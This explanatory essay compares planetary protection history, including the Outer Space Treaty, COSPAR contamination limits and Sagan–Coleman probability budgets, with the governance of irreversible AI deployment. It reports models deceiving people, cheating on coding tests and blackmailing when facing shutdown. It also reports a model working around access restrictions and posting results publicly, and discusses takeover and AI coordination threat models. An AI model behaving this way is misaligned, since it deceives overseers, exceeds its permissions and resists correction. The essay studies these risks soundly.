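# Governing First Deployments That Cannot Be Undone: Planetary Protection and AI

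## Planetary protection and the problem it was built for

Planetary protection is the set of rules and practices that keep Earth life from contaminating other worlds and keep possible alien life from harming Earth. Scientists began to press for it in the late 1950s, before any spacecraft had reached another planet, because they feared that an early mission might do damage that no later mission could repair. Space agencies have since had to decide, usually with little evidence, how much risk to accept in actions they might never be able to undo. Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) think they now face the same kind of problem.

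### When a failure is permanent

Engineers make most technologies safe by building a device, watching it break, working out why, and changing the design. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026), an essay about AI far more capable than people, gives the examples of an engineer who can build another toaster if the first has a flaw and a programmer who can rewrite a line of code and run the program again. Neither has to foresee every fault, only to survive the faults they meet and learn from them.

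Space probes allow less of this. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when, in November 1982, engineers on Earth sent it a software update to spare its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so no further update could reach the lander, and NASA lost it for good. As Yudkowsky stresses, the engineers had foreseen that they might need to make repairs from a distance and had built a way to do it, which the error destroyed.

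Even so, NASA had lost only a machine, and it could send others to the same planet. Contamination would be worse in this respect. If the lander had carried bacteria that went on to multiply in Martian soil, a cleaner successor would arrive on a planet that already had Earth life on it, and a positive result from its life-detection instruments would be hard to interpret. The contamination might also go unnoticed, unlike a loss of radio contact, and scientists could mistake the microbes for Martian life.

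In such cases, people mainly lose a check on their own reasoning. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, a 1954 American thermonuclear test whose designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. They could correct their calculations for the next bomb but could not recover the fallout, which caused a disputed number of deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. When there is no next attempt, people have to find such mistakes beforehand, through partial tests, analogy or expert argument, or leave a safety margin wide enough to absorb them. Much of planetary protection consists of these substitutes for learning from a failed attempt.

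### Forward and back contamination

Forward contamination means carrying Earth organisms or organic matter to another world. Back contamination means bringing possibly living extraterrestrial material into Earth's environment.

There is good evidence that microbes can survive the trip to Mars. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) cites experiments in orbit with spores, the tough dormant form of some bacteria. When shielded from the Sun's ultraviolet light, as they would be inside a spacecraft, about a quarter of the spores of one species survived a year in space, and one percent survived six years. A flight to Mars usually takes less than a year. Even after assembly in a clean room, spacecraft surfaces carry roughly a thousand spores per square metre. The National Research Council therefore thought it virtually certain that living microbes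 would reach Mars without special measures. It is much less clear whether they would find anywhere to grow. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), the international scientific body that maintains the planetary protection policy, considers the chance extremely low because most of the environments in question look hostile to all known life. However, COSPAR (2026) allows that there may be pockets where Earth organisms could grow.

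Forward contamination threatens the scientific search for life. Writing as a NASA official in *Planetary Quarantine*, Hall called the chance to examine the planets in their pristine state a "once-in-forever opportunity" and described two ways of losing it. A lander's instruments might detect microbes that came with the lander, or those microbes might spread and confuse every later study, perhaps destroying native life. Meltzer (2011) notes in *When Biospheres Collide*, a history of NASA's programme, that if life on Mars began independently of life on Earth, life might well be commonplace throughout the galaxy. Contamination could make it impossible to tell whether Martian life had a separate origin. That would be a large loss of knowledge, but it would not make anyone ill.

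Back contamination threatens Earth's biosphere and people who had no part in the mission. COSPAR ranks protecting Earth above every other planetary protection aim in Mars exploration. Forward protection lasts for a "period of biological exploration", during which a world must stay uncontaminated so that scientists can look for life there. COSPAR currently sets this period at 50 years from launch for Mars. Protection of Earth has no set end date, and its requirements are relaxed when evidence permits, as they were for the Moon after studies of returned material found no hazard.

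Scientists were already arguing in 1960 about how much weight to give a slight risk to Earth. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had warned that crews returning from another planet would be, in the words of Time's *Danger from Space?*, "potential dangers to all life on earth". Horowitz (1960), in *Back-contamination and the goals of exobiological research*, a memo to Lederberg, replied by comparing the risk to that of Columbus's voyage. Europeans might have kept Columbus in Spain if they had known he would bring home syphilis, he argued, but they would have let him go if they had also known what they would gain from the New World. Horowitz opposed any embargo on returning spacecraft for this reason, and also because he thought only laboratories on Earth could settle what Martian soil contains. The comparison is less reassuring than he meant it to be, because it counts only costs and benefits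 to Europe. As the foreword to Meltzer notes, the same contacts carried European diseases to the Americas and brought down several civilisations there. The comparison also assumes that the world would survive the harm, which Lederberg doubted.

### From CETEX to the Outer Space Treaty

Lederberg raised the alarm in December 1957, within weeks of the first Soviet satellites. In February 1958 the US National Academy of Sciences (1958) urged that early missions not "compromise and make impossible forever after critical scientific experiments". The academy took the matter to the International Council of Scientific Unions, partly, according to Meltzer, so that other countries would not see it as an American proposal. The council set up a Committee on Contamination by Extraterrestrial Exploration (CETEX), which met at The Hague that May.

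From the start, CETEX recommended different precautions for different worlds. In draft recommendations that its rapporteur sent to Lederberg in a letter, Alexander (1958), CETEX said that no Earth cell could multiply on the waterless Moon. It still wanted to confine lunar landings to limited areas, because large molecules from Earth might upset any "pre-life" chemistry in the lunar dust, and a dead bacterium could do this as easily as a live one. CETEX considered this possibility remote but important, and the precaution was simple. Mars seemed to have water, nitrogen, carbon oxides and light, so CETEX advised that no vehicle land there, even by accident, unless every precaution had been taken to exclude living organisms.

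CETEX, a temporary body, met for a second and last time in March 1959 and handed the problem to COSPAR, which the same council had created the previous October. WESTEX, a group of American scientists, complained that the second CETEX report still did not adequately represent the interests of biology. The Soviet Union objected to COSPAR's share of Western members and threatened to leave, but stayed after a compromise guaranteed both it and the United States a vice president. By 1964 COSPAR had resolved that contamination of Mars might "possibly even prevent for all time an unequivocal result" in the search for life, and it asked every launching authority to sterilise its probes adequately.

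Planetary protection later gained a basis in law through the Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967 and entered into force that October. Two of the treaty's articles (United Nations, 2002) underlie all later planetary protection policy.

Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private organization carries them out. Private activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party".

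Article IX obliges states to act "with due regard to the corresponding interests" of the other parties. They must explore in a way that avoids "harmful contamination" of celestial bodies and "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth" from extraterrestrial matter, and must adopt "appropriate measures for this purpose" where necessary. A state with reason to believe that its plans could cause harmful interference with other countries' peaceful activities in space must consult internationally before it proceeds. Another state with the same concern may request a consultation, but the article gives it no power to forbid the mission.

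### What the treaty leaves open

The treaty does not define "harmful contamination" or specify when measures are necessary or which ones are appropriate. One legal reading, reported by the National Research Council, is that if "harmful" adds anything to "contamination", it must mean harmful to the interests of other states, including their experiments and space programmes. On this reading, the treaty protects explorers from one another, so microbes on a world that no one wished to study would not count as harmful contamination.

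Others want to protect the worlds themselves, or whatever lives on them. An American task group on Jupiter's moon Europa cited both possible harm to Europan organisms and the integrity of future research as reasons for precautions. The planetary scientist Carl Sagan held that if Mars has life, even only microbes, people should leave the planet alone. Official policy is narrower and protects planets for research. Meltzer quotes Perry Stabekis, a long-serving contractor in NASA's planetary protection office, as describing it as "Planets for the sake of science". In most cases the two views recommend the same clean spacecraft. If a mission found life, however, protection for the sake of the search could begin to wind down, while those concerned for the organisms would now know there was something to protect. *A Pragmatic Approach to the "Harmful Contamination" Concept* (Williamson, 2010) would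 extend the idea beyond biology.

COSPAR's policy fills some of these gaps, but COSPAR itself calls it a voluntary standard without legal force. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) adds that the treaty does not even require states to use COSPAR. In practice they do, and national agencies enforce the guidance to some extent. NASA, for example, requires foreign agencies to follow it when they use NASA's assets. By 2018, half a century had passed without a serious dispute over the meaning of Article IX, despite its vague wording. The National Academies attribute this partly to favourable circumstances. Few countries flew missions that raised the issue, the dominant one supported the rules, no crews left Earth for other worlds after Apollo, and private companies were not yet involved.

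### Three instruments

COSPAR and the space agencies have relied mainly on a probability target, mission categories and quarantine to turn a vague duty into instructions for engineers.

A probability target is a limit on the chance that Earth organisms will reach another world and multiply there. For many years the limit was one in a thousand for each planet. According to Hall, NASA's quarantine officials divided it among the expected missions, and each project then had to show that it would stay within its share. This method makes the accepted risk explicit, but it requires numerical estimates for events that nobody has seen.

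Most projects can skip that calculation because missions are sorted into categories. In 1984 COSPAR followed NASA in replacing the general probability criterion with five categories, I to V, which set a mission's requirements by its target and type of contact. A flight to a body of no interest for studying the origin of life falls into Category I and has no special requirements. A Mars orbiter belongs to Category III, a Mars lander to Category IV, and a mission that brings material back to Earth to Category V. However, the 2026 policy again uses probabilities for the icy worlds of the outer solar system.

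Quarantine isolates returning crews, samples and equipment until tests or time give reason to think them harmless. NASA quarantined the first astronauts to return from the Moon, and a similar approach applies to "restricted Earth return" missions, whose samples must stay contained until they have been sterilised or shown to be safe. Unlike the other instruments, quarantine lets people study the suspected hazard itself before deciding whether to release it, and they can still change their minds as long as the container holds.

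### Why AI deployment enters the comparison

The AI systems at issue are frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Developers can deploy them in several ways, some easier to undo than others. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model before or without public release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) describes models that already do AI research, generate training data and help to maintain the systems on which later models depend. It includes models that do this work even if the public can also use them. A model in that position could manipulate safety research or corrupt the training of its successors if it had acquired unintended goals or an attacker had compromised it. Open-weight release is at the other extreme. The developer publishes the model's trained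 parameters, called weights, so anyone can copy and run them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

The comparison with spaceflight rests on these possibilities. Yudkowsky uses lost Mars probes to argue that a method of correcting errors, however clever, does not turn a single attempt into many. Whether AI development really contains a "critical try", an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt, is disputed, and the essay *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* examines several things the phrase might mean. Policymakers are in much the same position as CETEX was in 1958. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while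 waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

People have drawn different lessons from the space precedent. According to Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck*, the historian Dagomar Degroot thinks the Apollo programme tended to play down unlikely catastrophes in favour of likelier, smaller threats, and he sees the same tendency in the handling of AI. Ray's *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11* instead emphasises how much effort the American government put into guarding against an entirely hypothetical danger. Both could be right, since a government can pay for an elaborate quarantine that still leaks.

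A microbe reproduces unaided wherever conditions allow, whereas an AI model needs computers and electricity. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can ordinarily switch it off, and even openly released weights do not multiply on their own. Engineers can remove bacteria from a Mars spacecraft without affecting its purpose, although the cleaning costs money and may strain the equipment. With AI, the ability that makes a model useful may also make it dangerous. Some people would also misuse a powerful model on purpose, while mission planners worry about contaminating Mars by accident.

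Testing also differs. Biologists can expose an Earth bacterium to simulated Martian conditions without worrying that it will recognise the simulation. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. However, AI developers can examine their models at length, while nobody has ever had a Martian organism to examine. Planetary protection was also shaped by a few state agencies that for decades faced no commercial pressure to land first, whereas competing private companies build most frontier models.

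## Deciding whether there is a second try

Planetary protection is expensive, and nobody would want to take the same precautions with every launch or new piece of software. The precautions are worthwhile when a failure would rule out another attempt, so people first have to work out whether it would. People often conflate four properties when discussing this: irreversibility (whether anyone can undo the damage), severity (how bad it is), novelty (how unlike earlier trials the action is) and speed (whether there is time to correct a failure before it is complete).

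### A test with four questions

Whether there is a second try depends on which failure is meant and on who would want to try again. NASA lost its Mars Observer probe in 1993. A scientist or manager who had staked part of a career on the mission could regard it as a single attempt, as Yudkowsky notes in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, but humanity could still send other probes.

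Once the failure is clear, the first question is whether anyone could restore the earlier state or repeat the attempt from about the same starting point. Being able to do so in principle is not enough. A reader of *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, a 2024 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, pointed out that a process may continue because people cannot stop it or because they will not. The second question is whether people would notice the failure early enough to step in. If the failure is permanent and nobody could catch it in time, there is no second try.

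Severity and novelty do not change that answer, but they affect how to respond to it. More severe possible harm justifies more caution, and greater novelty makes a forecast of safety less trustworthy. Carlsmith gives the example of taking a sip from a newly bought bottle of water. If the water contained a deadly poison, the drinker would not live to learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this, because people have drunk from a great many such bottles and the risk is extremely low.

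| Failure | Can anyone undo it? | How bad is it? | How unlike earlier trials? | Is there time to correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lost space probe | No, but an agency can build another | Money, data, careers | Fairly: engineers build many probes for a single mission | Sometimes |
| Earth microbes multiplying on Mars | Probably not | Evidence about the origin of life, perhaps native life | Very: nobody has seen it happen | Perhaps, if anyone notices |
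| Published weights of a dangerous AI model | No | Depends on what the model can do | Partly: each release resembles earlier ones | Only before publication |
| A powerful AI that resists correction | Not if it succeeds | Up to human extinction | Disputed | Disputed |

Viking 1 shows that a failure can be irreversible without being severe. According to NASA, the lander's primary mission had ended in November 1976, six years before the faulty command, and by 1982 it was sending home weather reports. NASA therefore lost rather little when it lost the lander permanently. Contamination of Mars would unfold much more slowly, but the extra time would help only if people knew that something was wrong.

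### The argument that AI allows one attempt

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that developers get only one real attempt at aligning sufficiently powerful systems. The essay appears on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. His argument has roughly six steps.

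1. Some future AI will be able to kill everyone if it tries.
2. If that AI is unaligned it will do so, and nobody will be left to try again.
3. Developers therefore cannot align it by letting it do lethal things and correcting the results. They have to develop their methods on systems, or in settings, where a failure is survivable.
4. Methods that work there may not work on the dangerous system. It will have options that weaker systems lacked, and some problems will first appear only when it has them.
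5. Developers cannot put off the attempt for ever, because computing hardware and knowledge of algorithms keep spreading. Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the first developer could destroy the world, five others could too.
6. So the methods have to work first time, against a deadline, in conditions that nobody has tried.

Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible in principle. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. He considers the deadline and the single attempt each dangerous enough on its own. The deadline limits how long people have to prepare, whereas speed, in the four-question test, concerns how long they have to react once a failure has begun.

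Most of the dispute is about whether success in safe conditions carries over to dangerous ones. On this question, Yudkowsky's 2026 essay discusses the loss of Mars Observer. NASA approved the mission in 1984, spent $813 million on it, launched it in September 1992 and lost contact after 330 days, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess afterwards was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, chambers that simulated space, essentially exact knowledge of the physics and years to plan the flight, but no ground test had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage without gravity. Yudkowsky adds that AI developers understand what goes on inside their models far less well than NASA understood conditions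 in space.

Spaceflight offers counterexamples too. Carlsmith mentions the Moon landing, a complicated task that people got right on the first try after practising in similar enough, lower-stakes settings. Viking 1, NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, also succeeded. Mars Observer shows that careful preparation can fall short, but a single case can't establish how often that happens, let alone how often it would happen with AI.

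Another common answer to Yudkowsky is that AI development consists of many small steps, most of which do no lasting harm when they go wrong. He replies with the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building along its borders in 1929. France could survive losing any one of its many clashes with German soldiers in 1940, but it had only one chance to prepare for the war. The German army came through a gap in the fortifications at the Ardennes forest and conquered the country before France could correct the mistake. A project can therefore fail permanently even if most of its steps are recoverable.

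### Why a repair channel is not enough

Developers can retrain a model, restrict what it does or switch it off, but these safeguards do not guarantee a second try. Viking 1's engineers had a comparable safeguard in the radio link they used to update the lander's software. Yudkowsky likens such safeguards to the wings of an aeroplane, which hold it up without making it weightless. The engineers still could not physically reach the lander, so they could not repair a fault in the link itself or one that software could not fix. JPL, the NASA laboratory operating the lander, lost contact with it, sent commands for several months and then gave up.

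Suppose a probe has a 20 percent chance of developing a fatal fault, and engineers can fix nine in ten such faults by radio. The chance of losing the probe drops to 2 percent, plus the chance that an update itself causes the loss, as one did on Viking. That reduction is well worth the cost of the radio, but if the probe is lost anyway, it still cannot be recovered.

The sum also assumes that the link works as well on a faulty probe as on a sound one. This is often a fair assumption for a space probe, since a leaking valve does not affect the radio. It could be badly wrong for AI, because a model with goals its developers did not intend would have a reason to stop them from changing those goals. Repair would then be most likely to fail where it was most needed. MIRI expects such a system to give no sign of the problem until it is nearly certain of winning.

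### Whether a critical try has to come

An AI can successfully resist correction only if it is powerful enough relative to everyone and everything that might oppose it. Carlsmith's 2024 essay therefore ties the critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability of AI systems to kill or disempower all humans if they try. People's safety depends on the AI's motives only once it has this advantage, because any earlier attempt would fail. Carlsmith describes four forms the advantage could take, some of which people might prevent more easily than others.

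In the simplest case, a single AI could take over without help. Carlsmith thinks people should try to avoid this, and plausibly can, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to any one system.

A group of AIs might also be able to take over by acting together. This is harder to rule out than a takeover by a single AI, because the obvious defence against one very capable AI is to have other capable AIs guard computer networks, supervise its work or run the opposing army. Together, those defenders might then have the power that people wanted to deny the first AI. People could still try to cut off any private channels the AIs could use to coordinate.

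That precaution would not help if many AIs sought power at about the same time without any agreement. A war or natural disaster might make the attempt look promising to all of them at once, or one might start and others join in. Carlsmith considers this short-term correlation the hardest of the four to avoid. People would have a better chance if the attempts were more spread out. If two AIs escaped from their developers six months apart, there might be time to deal with the first and recover before the second, but a gap of a few days might be too short.

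On this account, whether there is a critical try depends partly on how people arrange the world around the AI. A critical try may also be hard to recognise, because the chance of a successful takeover may rise steadily from one system to the next, with no clear first moment of danger. A developer who relies on an AI being too weak to take over is betting that it is, and Carlsmith counts that bet as a critical try too.

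Yudkowsky objects that a plan in which several AIs keep one another in check is itself the single attempt, because everyone dies if it fails. He is right that people would not get a second try after such a failure. But Carlsmith's distinction still matters in practice, because if people did manage to keep every AI too weak to take over, they could find and fix an unaligned one.

### How much survivable trials teach

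In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the best-known reply to the 2022 essay, Christiano (2022) accepted its central claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejected the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then, and he accused Yudkowsky of often equivocating between the two claims. Yudkowsky had in fact written that people could gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. His defenders say that he has always asked whether people can learn enough, and that his critics keep responding as if he had asked whether people can learn anything.

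Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot that is useful, for several reasons. They can build small models of the failures they fear, and they can measure their progress in understanding an AI system's internal workings against standards they do not yet meet. Developers also train systems continuously as ability rises, so their methods need not work across one large jump in ability. Because developers keep rewarding impressive work, a system that hid its abilities while waiting for a chance to use them would do badly in training. Dangerous skills should therefore appear in weaker forms first. Christiano also expects AI to be speeding up alignment research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

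Christiano is less hopeful about institutions. Engineers usually solve a problem because their product does not work until they do. But he thinks companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. More evidence from weaker systems would not fix this, because companies would be failing to use the lessons already available.

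Some later evidence favours Christiano. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, describes how Anthropic, the AI company where he leads alignment research, responded to worrying behaviour in its early 2025 models. Some of them deceived people or cheated on programming tests. The company used an AI auditor to place each model in scenarios that might tempt it to misbehave, such as an imminent shutdown, and a separate AI to judge its behaviour. Scores improved markedly over about six months. After some fairly simple additions to the training, one kind of misbehaviour that had included blackmail fell to almost zero and stayed there in later models. Leike concludes that developers can adapt their safeguards gradually as models improve. He thinks they only need to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and can be trusted to do it, rather than align a superintelligence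 directly.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, goes further and thinks people can fail at alignment many times and still be all right. In his view, new models cost too much, improve too slowly during training and follow too smooth a trend for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage.

Leike himself says the field is still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce. When they no longer can, they will be improving scores on tests they cannot inspect or fully trust. He also warns that automated research might speed up AI progress so much that little time remains. A commenter on his essay worried that if AI does the research, copies of one model, or several closely related models, might all make the same subtle mistake. Human science works partly because separate groups make different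 mistakes and catch one another's. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also describes alignment as improving as models become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

Carlsmith returned to the problem in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). He considers it hard because developers must observe an AI when it has no real opportunity to take over and infer how it will behave when it has one. Such an inference may still be possible. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had one. Yudkowsky compares the problem to lending someone ten dollars to decide whether to trust them with a billion, which reveals little because a clever thief would repay the ten. Unlike the friend, the thief has a reason to fake good behavior, and nobody can yet be sure which of them a very capable AI would resemble.

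AI does have some advantages as a subject of study. Developers can put a model through far more situations than any person has ever faced, at computer speed, and can vary one detail at a time to find out what triggers bad behaviour. But models may recognise tests, and fewer tests are safe to run as models become more capable. Even talking to a system might be dangerous if it were good enough at manipulation. Carlsmith adds that the first leap to dangerous conditions would not be the last, because each more powerful system would bring another. Success the first time would be some evidence that the methods work, and the AI that people had made safe could help with the next leap.

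Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, stated the disagreement most clearly in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay. He wrote that each level of AI ability carries some probability of a catastrophe from which people could not recover, and that work with weaker systems can reduce this probability substantially. The size of the reduction depends on how long people have the weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks expects that he and Yudkowsky disagree about how large the reduction is, and he found nothing in the essay that settles the question.

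Leike's results are good evidence that lessons carry over from one model to the next while people can still understand and stop both models. But they also do not settle whether there is a second try. They would be much stronger evidence if the same methods still worked once the models' output was too complicated for their overseers to judge.

### Iterative deployment

Leading developers study weaker systems in the laboratory, but they also release them and learn from what happens, a policy known as iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, makes the case in full. The company once expected AI to change the world in a single sudden step and, in keeping with that view, initially held back its early language model GPT-2. It now sees AI development as a series of gradually more useful systems. It argues that in such a series, the way to make the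 next system safe is to learn from the current one, while society gets time to adapt. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* objects that progress can be continuous without being slow. OpenAI itself expects the world to change more than it has since the 1500s, starting within a few years. Even if that change is steady, it might leave very little time to learn from each system. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought OpenAI's post biased the company towards releasing a model unless someone could prove that it was an immediate danger.

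OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides the most persuasive example so far for iterative deployment. OpenAI had given a small number of staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, including by working around restrictions on what it could reach. OpenAI suspended access, turned the incidents into new tests, and added a monitor that watches a whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. Without the deployment, OpenAI might not have found these problems until many more people were using the model.

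All of this depended on OpenAI's ability to withdraw the model, but withdrawing a model does not reverse everything it has done. In one incident the model got past restrictions on outside access and published its results on a public website, though it had been told to post them only internally. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people had already seen the method, a faster way to train small language models, and several used it in record-breaking work. The leak did no harm because the information itself was harmless.

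### Weights that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible act by AI developers today. The developer gives up even the ability to suspend access. It can release an improved version, but nobody has to adopt it.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation began in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, took the report to mean that removing such models once they had become established would take several years and billions of dollars of public money.

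In the foreword to the report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairs use the years and billions to describe an earlier technology, the telecommunications equipment of the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. They fear that AI is following the same pattern. They write that people can download an AI model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, so that tracing its descendants is "far harder than locating a piece of equipment". Replacing models, they say, "can take months of work".

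A company that regrets its choice of model can reverse it, with months of work and some expense, and end up roughly where it started. But no replacement programme would reach a criminal who has kept a copy, and the chairs note that anyone can strip the safeguards from one recent Chinese model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The time it takes to remove a model is therefore a measure of dependence on a supplier, and it does not apply to deliberate misuse, because people who want to keep the model will not remove it.

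Publishing a weak model's weights is as irreversible as publishing a strong one's, but for most purposes it does no harm. Some of the damage from a more capable model may be temporary, because defenders with enough time can fix the software flaws it helps attackers find. A new release also adds less risk when equally capable weights are already public. The release that most needs scrutiny is the first to make a dangerous ability freely available, and it can come soon after the ability first appears. The House chairs cite a September 2026 finding by an American developer that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as a model that its American developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

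## Setting an acceptable probability

Once people know that a failure would be permanent, they have to decide what probability of failure they will accept. At first NASA accepted none. In October 1959 Abe Silverstein, its director of space flight programmes, ordered staff to sterilise any payload that might hit a celestial body. Taken literally, the order meant killing or removing every microbe on board. Even hospitals do not achieve that, and treatment harsh enough to come close could have wrecked the instruments. Meltzer describes how NASA, under great time pressure, settled for making contamination unlikely, which required someone to set a maximum acceptable probability.

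### The best that sterilisation could do

At a NASA conference in July 1962, L. D. Jaffe of JPL estimated that the best sterilisation methods then available could reduce the chance of a surviving microbe to about 1 in 10,000 per landing. The participants adopted that figure as their goal. Because it was based on what engineers could achieve, it would have matched the right level of risk for Mars only by coincidence.

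Jaffe then adjusted the figure for each target. He thought a microbe released on Mars was almost certain to grow, so the limit on contaminating Mars was also the limit on releasing living microbes there. Venus looked much more hostile, and he put the chance of a microbe finding suitable conditions in its upper atmosphere at about 1 in 1,000. A mission to Venus could therefore run a 1 in 10 risk of releasing living organisms and still keep the risk of contamination to 1 in 10,000. The final guidelines were more cautious and allowed unsterilised hardware a 1 in 100 chance of hitting Venus.

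### A budget for the whole exploration of Mars

A limit on the risk of one landing leaves open how much risk a long series of landings may add up to. Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman addressed this in an analysis that COSPAR used in 1964 and they published in 1965. They wanted scientists to complete a large number of biological experiments on Mars before there was much chance that a spacecraft had contaminated it. They asked for 99.9 percent confidence in this outcome, which left a risk of 1 in 1,000 for the entire programme. Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967), in *Contamination of Mars*, described this figure as a measure of their commitment to the goal. No experiment could have produced it, because it was a judgement about how much an uncontaminated Mars was worth.

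According to the National Research Council, Sagan and Coleman assumed that the programme would consist of 60 landers, 30 flybys and orbiters, and 1,200 experiments. They gave half of the 1 in 1,000 budget to the landers and half to the flybys and orbiters, which might hit Mars by accident. Because probabilities this small approximately add up, each half can be divided by the number of craft that share it. Each lander gets about 0.8 in 100,000, and each flyby or orbiter gets about 1.7 in 100,000.

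Each lander's share of the acceptable risk, 0.8 in 100,000, limits the probability of contaminating the planet, but engineers need a limit on the number of microbes. Sagan and Coleman assumed that a microbe released on Mars had a 1 in 100 chance of surviving, growing and spreading, though how anyone could know that chance is a separate problem. Dividing the lander's share by that chance gives the limit, which is an average of about 0.0008 living microbes released per lander.

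Sagan and Coleman's own answer was stricter, at 2 in 10,000. *A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, which grew out of comments to a NASA subcommittee in December 1965, explains why: their formula implied far more than 60 landers. They wanted 1,200 successful experiments, with 20 experiments on each lander, but they also assumed that only about one experiment in ten would both work and suit the conditions it met, and that one lander in ten would break down after landing. At those rates, 60 landers would complete about 108 experiments. If one lander in ten also failed to arrive safely, the programme would need roughly 740 landers to complete 1,200, which the critic called clearly unrealistic for a single decade. The critic also found a logarithm error that had made the published limits two to three times too loose.

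Planning for far too many landers made each one's allowance too small, while the logarithms made it too large. The critic did not conclude that COSPAR should simply put in better numbers. No one can directly observe whether a lander has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying a live microbe, but technicians do choose how long to heat it. The critic imagined a 2,000-pound lander made entirely of garden soil, containing some 2 trillion spores. Heating it for fifteen times as long as it takes to kill nine-tenths of the spores would have brought even this lander within a reasonable share of the budget, without a clean room or any counting of microbes.

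### COSPAR's limits

COSPAR set its first limits at Florence in May 1964. It convened a study group whose members each gave a best estimate for every quantity in Sagan and Coleman's formula, and they then discussed the results until they reached a final value. The Soviet member, the microbiologist A. A. Imshenetsky, was ill and missed the session. COSPAR's executive council accepted two limits from the group:

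- The probability that a spacecraft meant to land or enter the atmosphere carries even one living organism must be below 1 in 10,000.
- The probability that an unsterilised flyby or orbiter hits the planet by accident must be no more than 3 in 100,000.

The critic tried to work out what programme of missions these limits implied. If the total risk of 1 in 1,000 was split equally, as Sagan and Coleman had done, it would cover about 555 landers but only about 17 flybys and orbiters. That made little sense, since every lander needs a craft to carry it to Mars, and that craft might crash too.

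The limits make more sense with the original numbers. If a microbe has a 1 in 100 chance of growing, 60 landers at 1 in 10,000 each contribute a total risk of 6 in 100,000. Thirty flybys and orbiters at 3 in 100,000 each contribute 90 in 100,000, assuming that any crash contaminates the planet. The sum is 96 in 100,000, just under 1 in 1,000. But flybys and orbiters account for more than nine-tenths of that total, and the published reasoning doesn't explain why. COSPAR may have held landers to the strictest standard it thought sterilisation could reach, the same 1 in 10,000 that Jaffe had proposed, and been more lenient where careful steering was the only safeguard.

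In May 1966 a COSPAR subcommittee recommended limiting the total probability of contaminating a planet of biological interest to 1 in 1,000 over the whole period of biological exploration. The National Research Council dates COSPAR's agreement to 1969, while the National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017) dates the change to 1967. COSPAR then divided the total among nations, allotting 4.4 in 10,000 each to the United States and the Soviet Union and 1.2 in 10,000 to all other countries together.

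Each country divided its own share. NASA's planetary quarantine officer first gave the two Viking missions 7.2 in 100,000 each. The officer later raised their combined allowance to 2 in 10,000, nearly half of the American total, because earlier Mariner missions to Mars had gone well. This makes some sense, because planners must set aside part of the budget before a flyby in case the spacecraft crashes, and they can reassign that part once it has safely passed the planet. They can't do the same with a lander's allowance, because the lander stays on the surface and its microbes might escape years later.

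### Arguments over the limits

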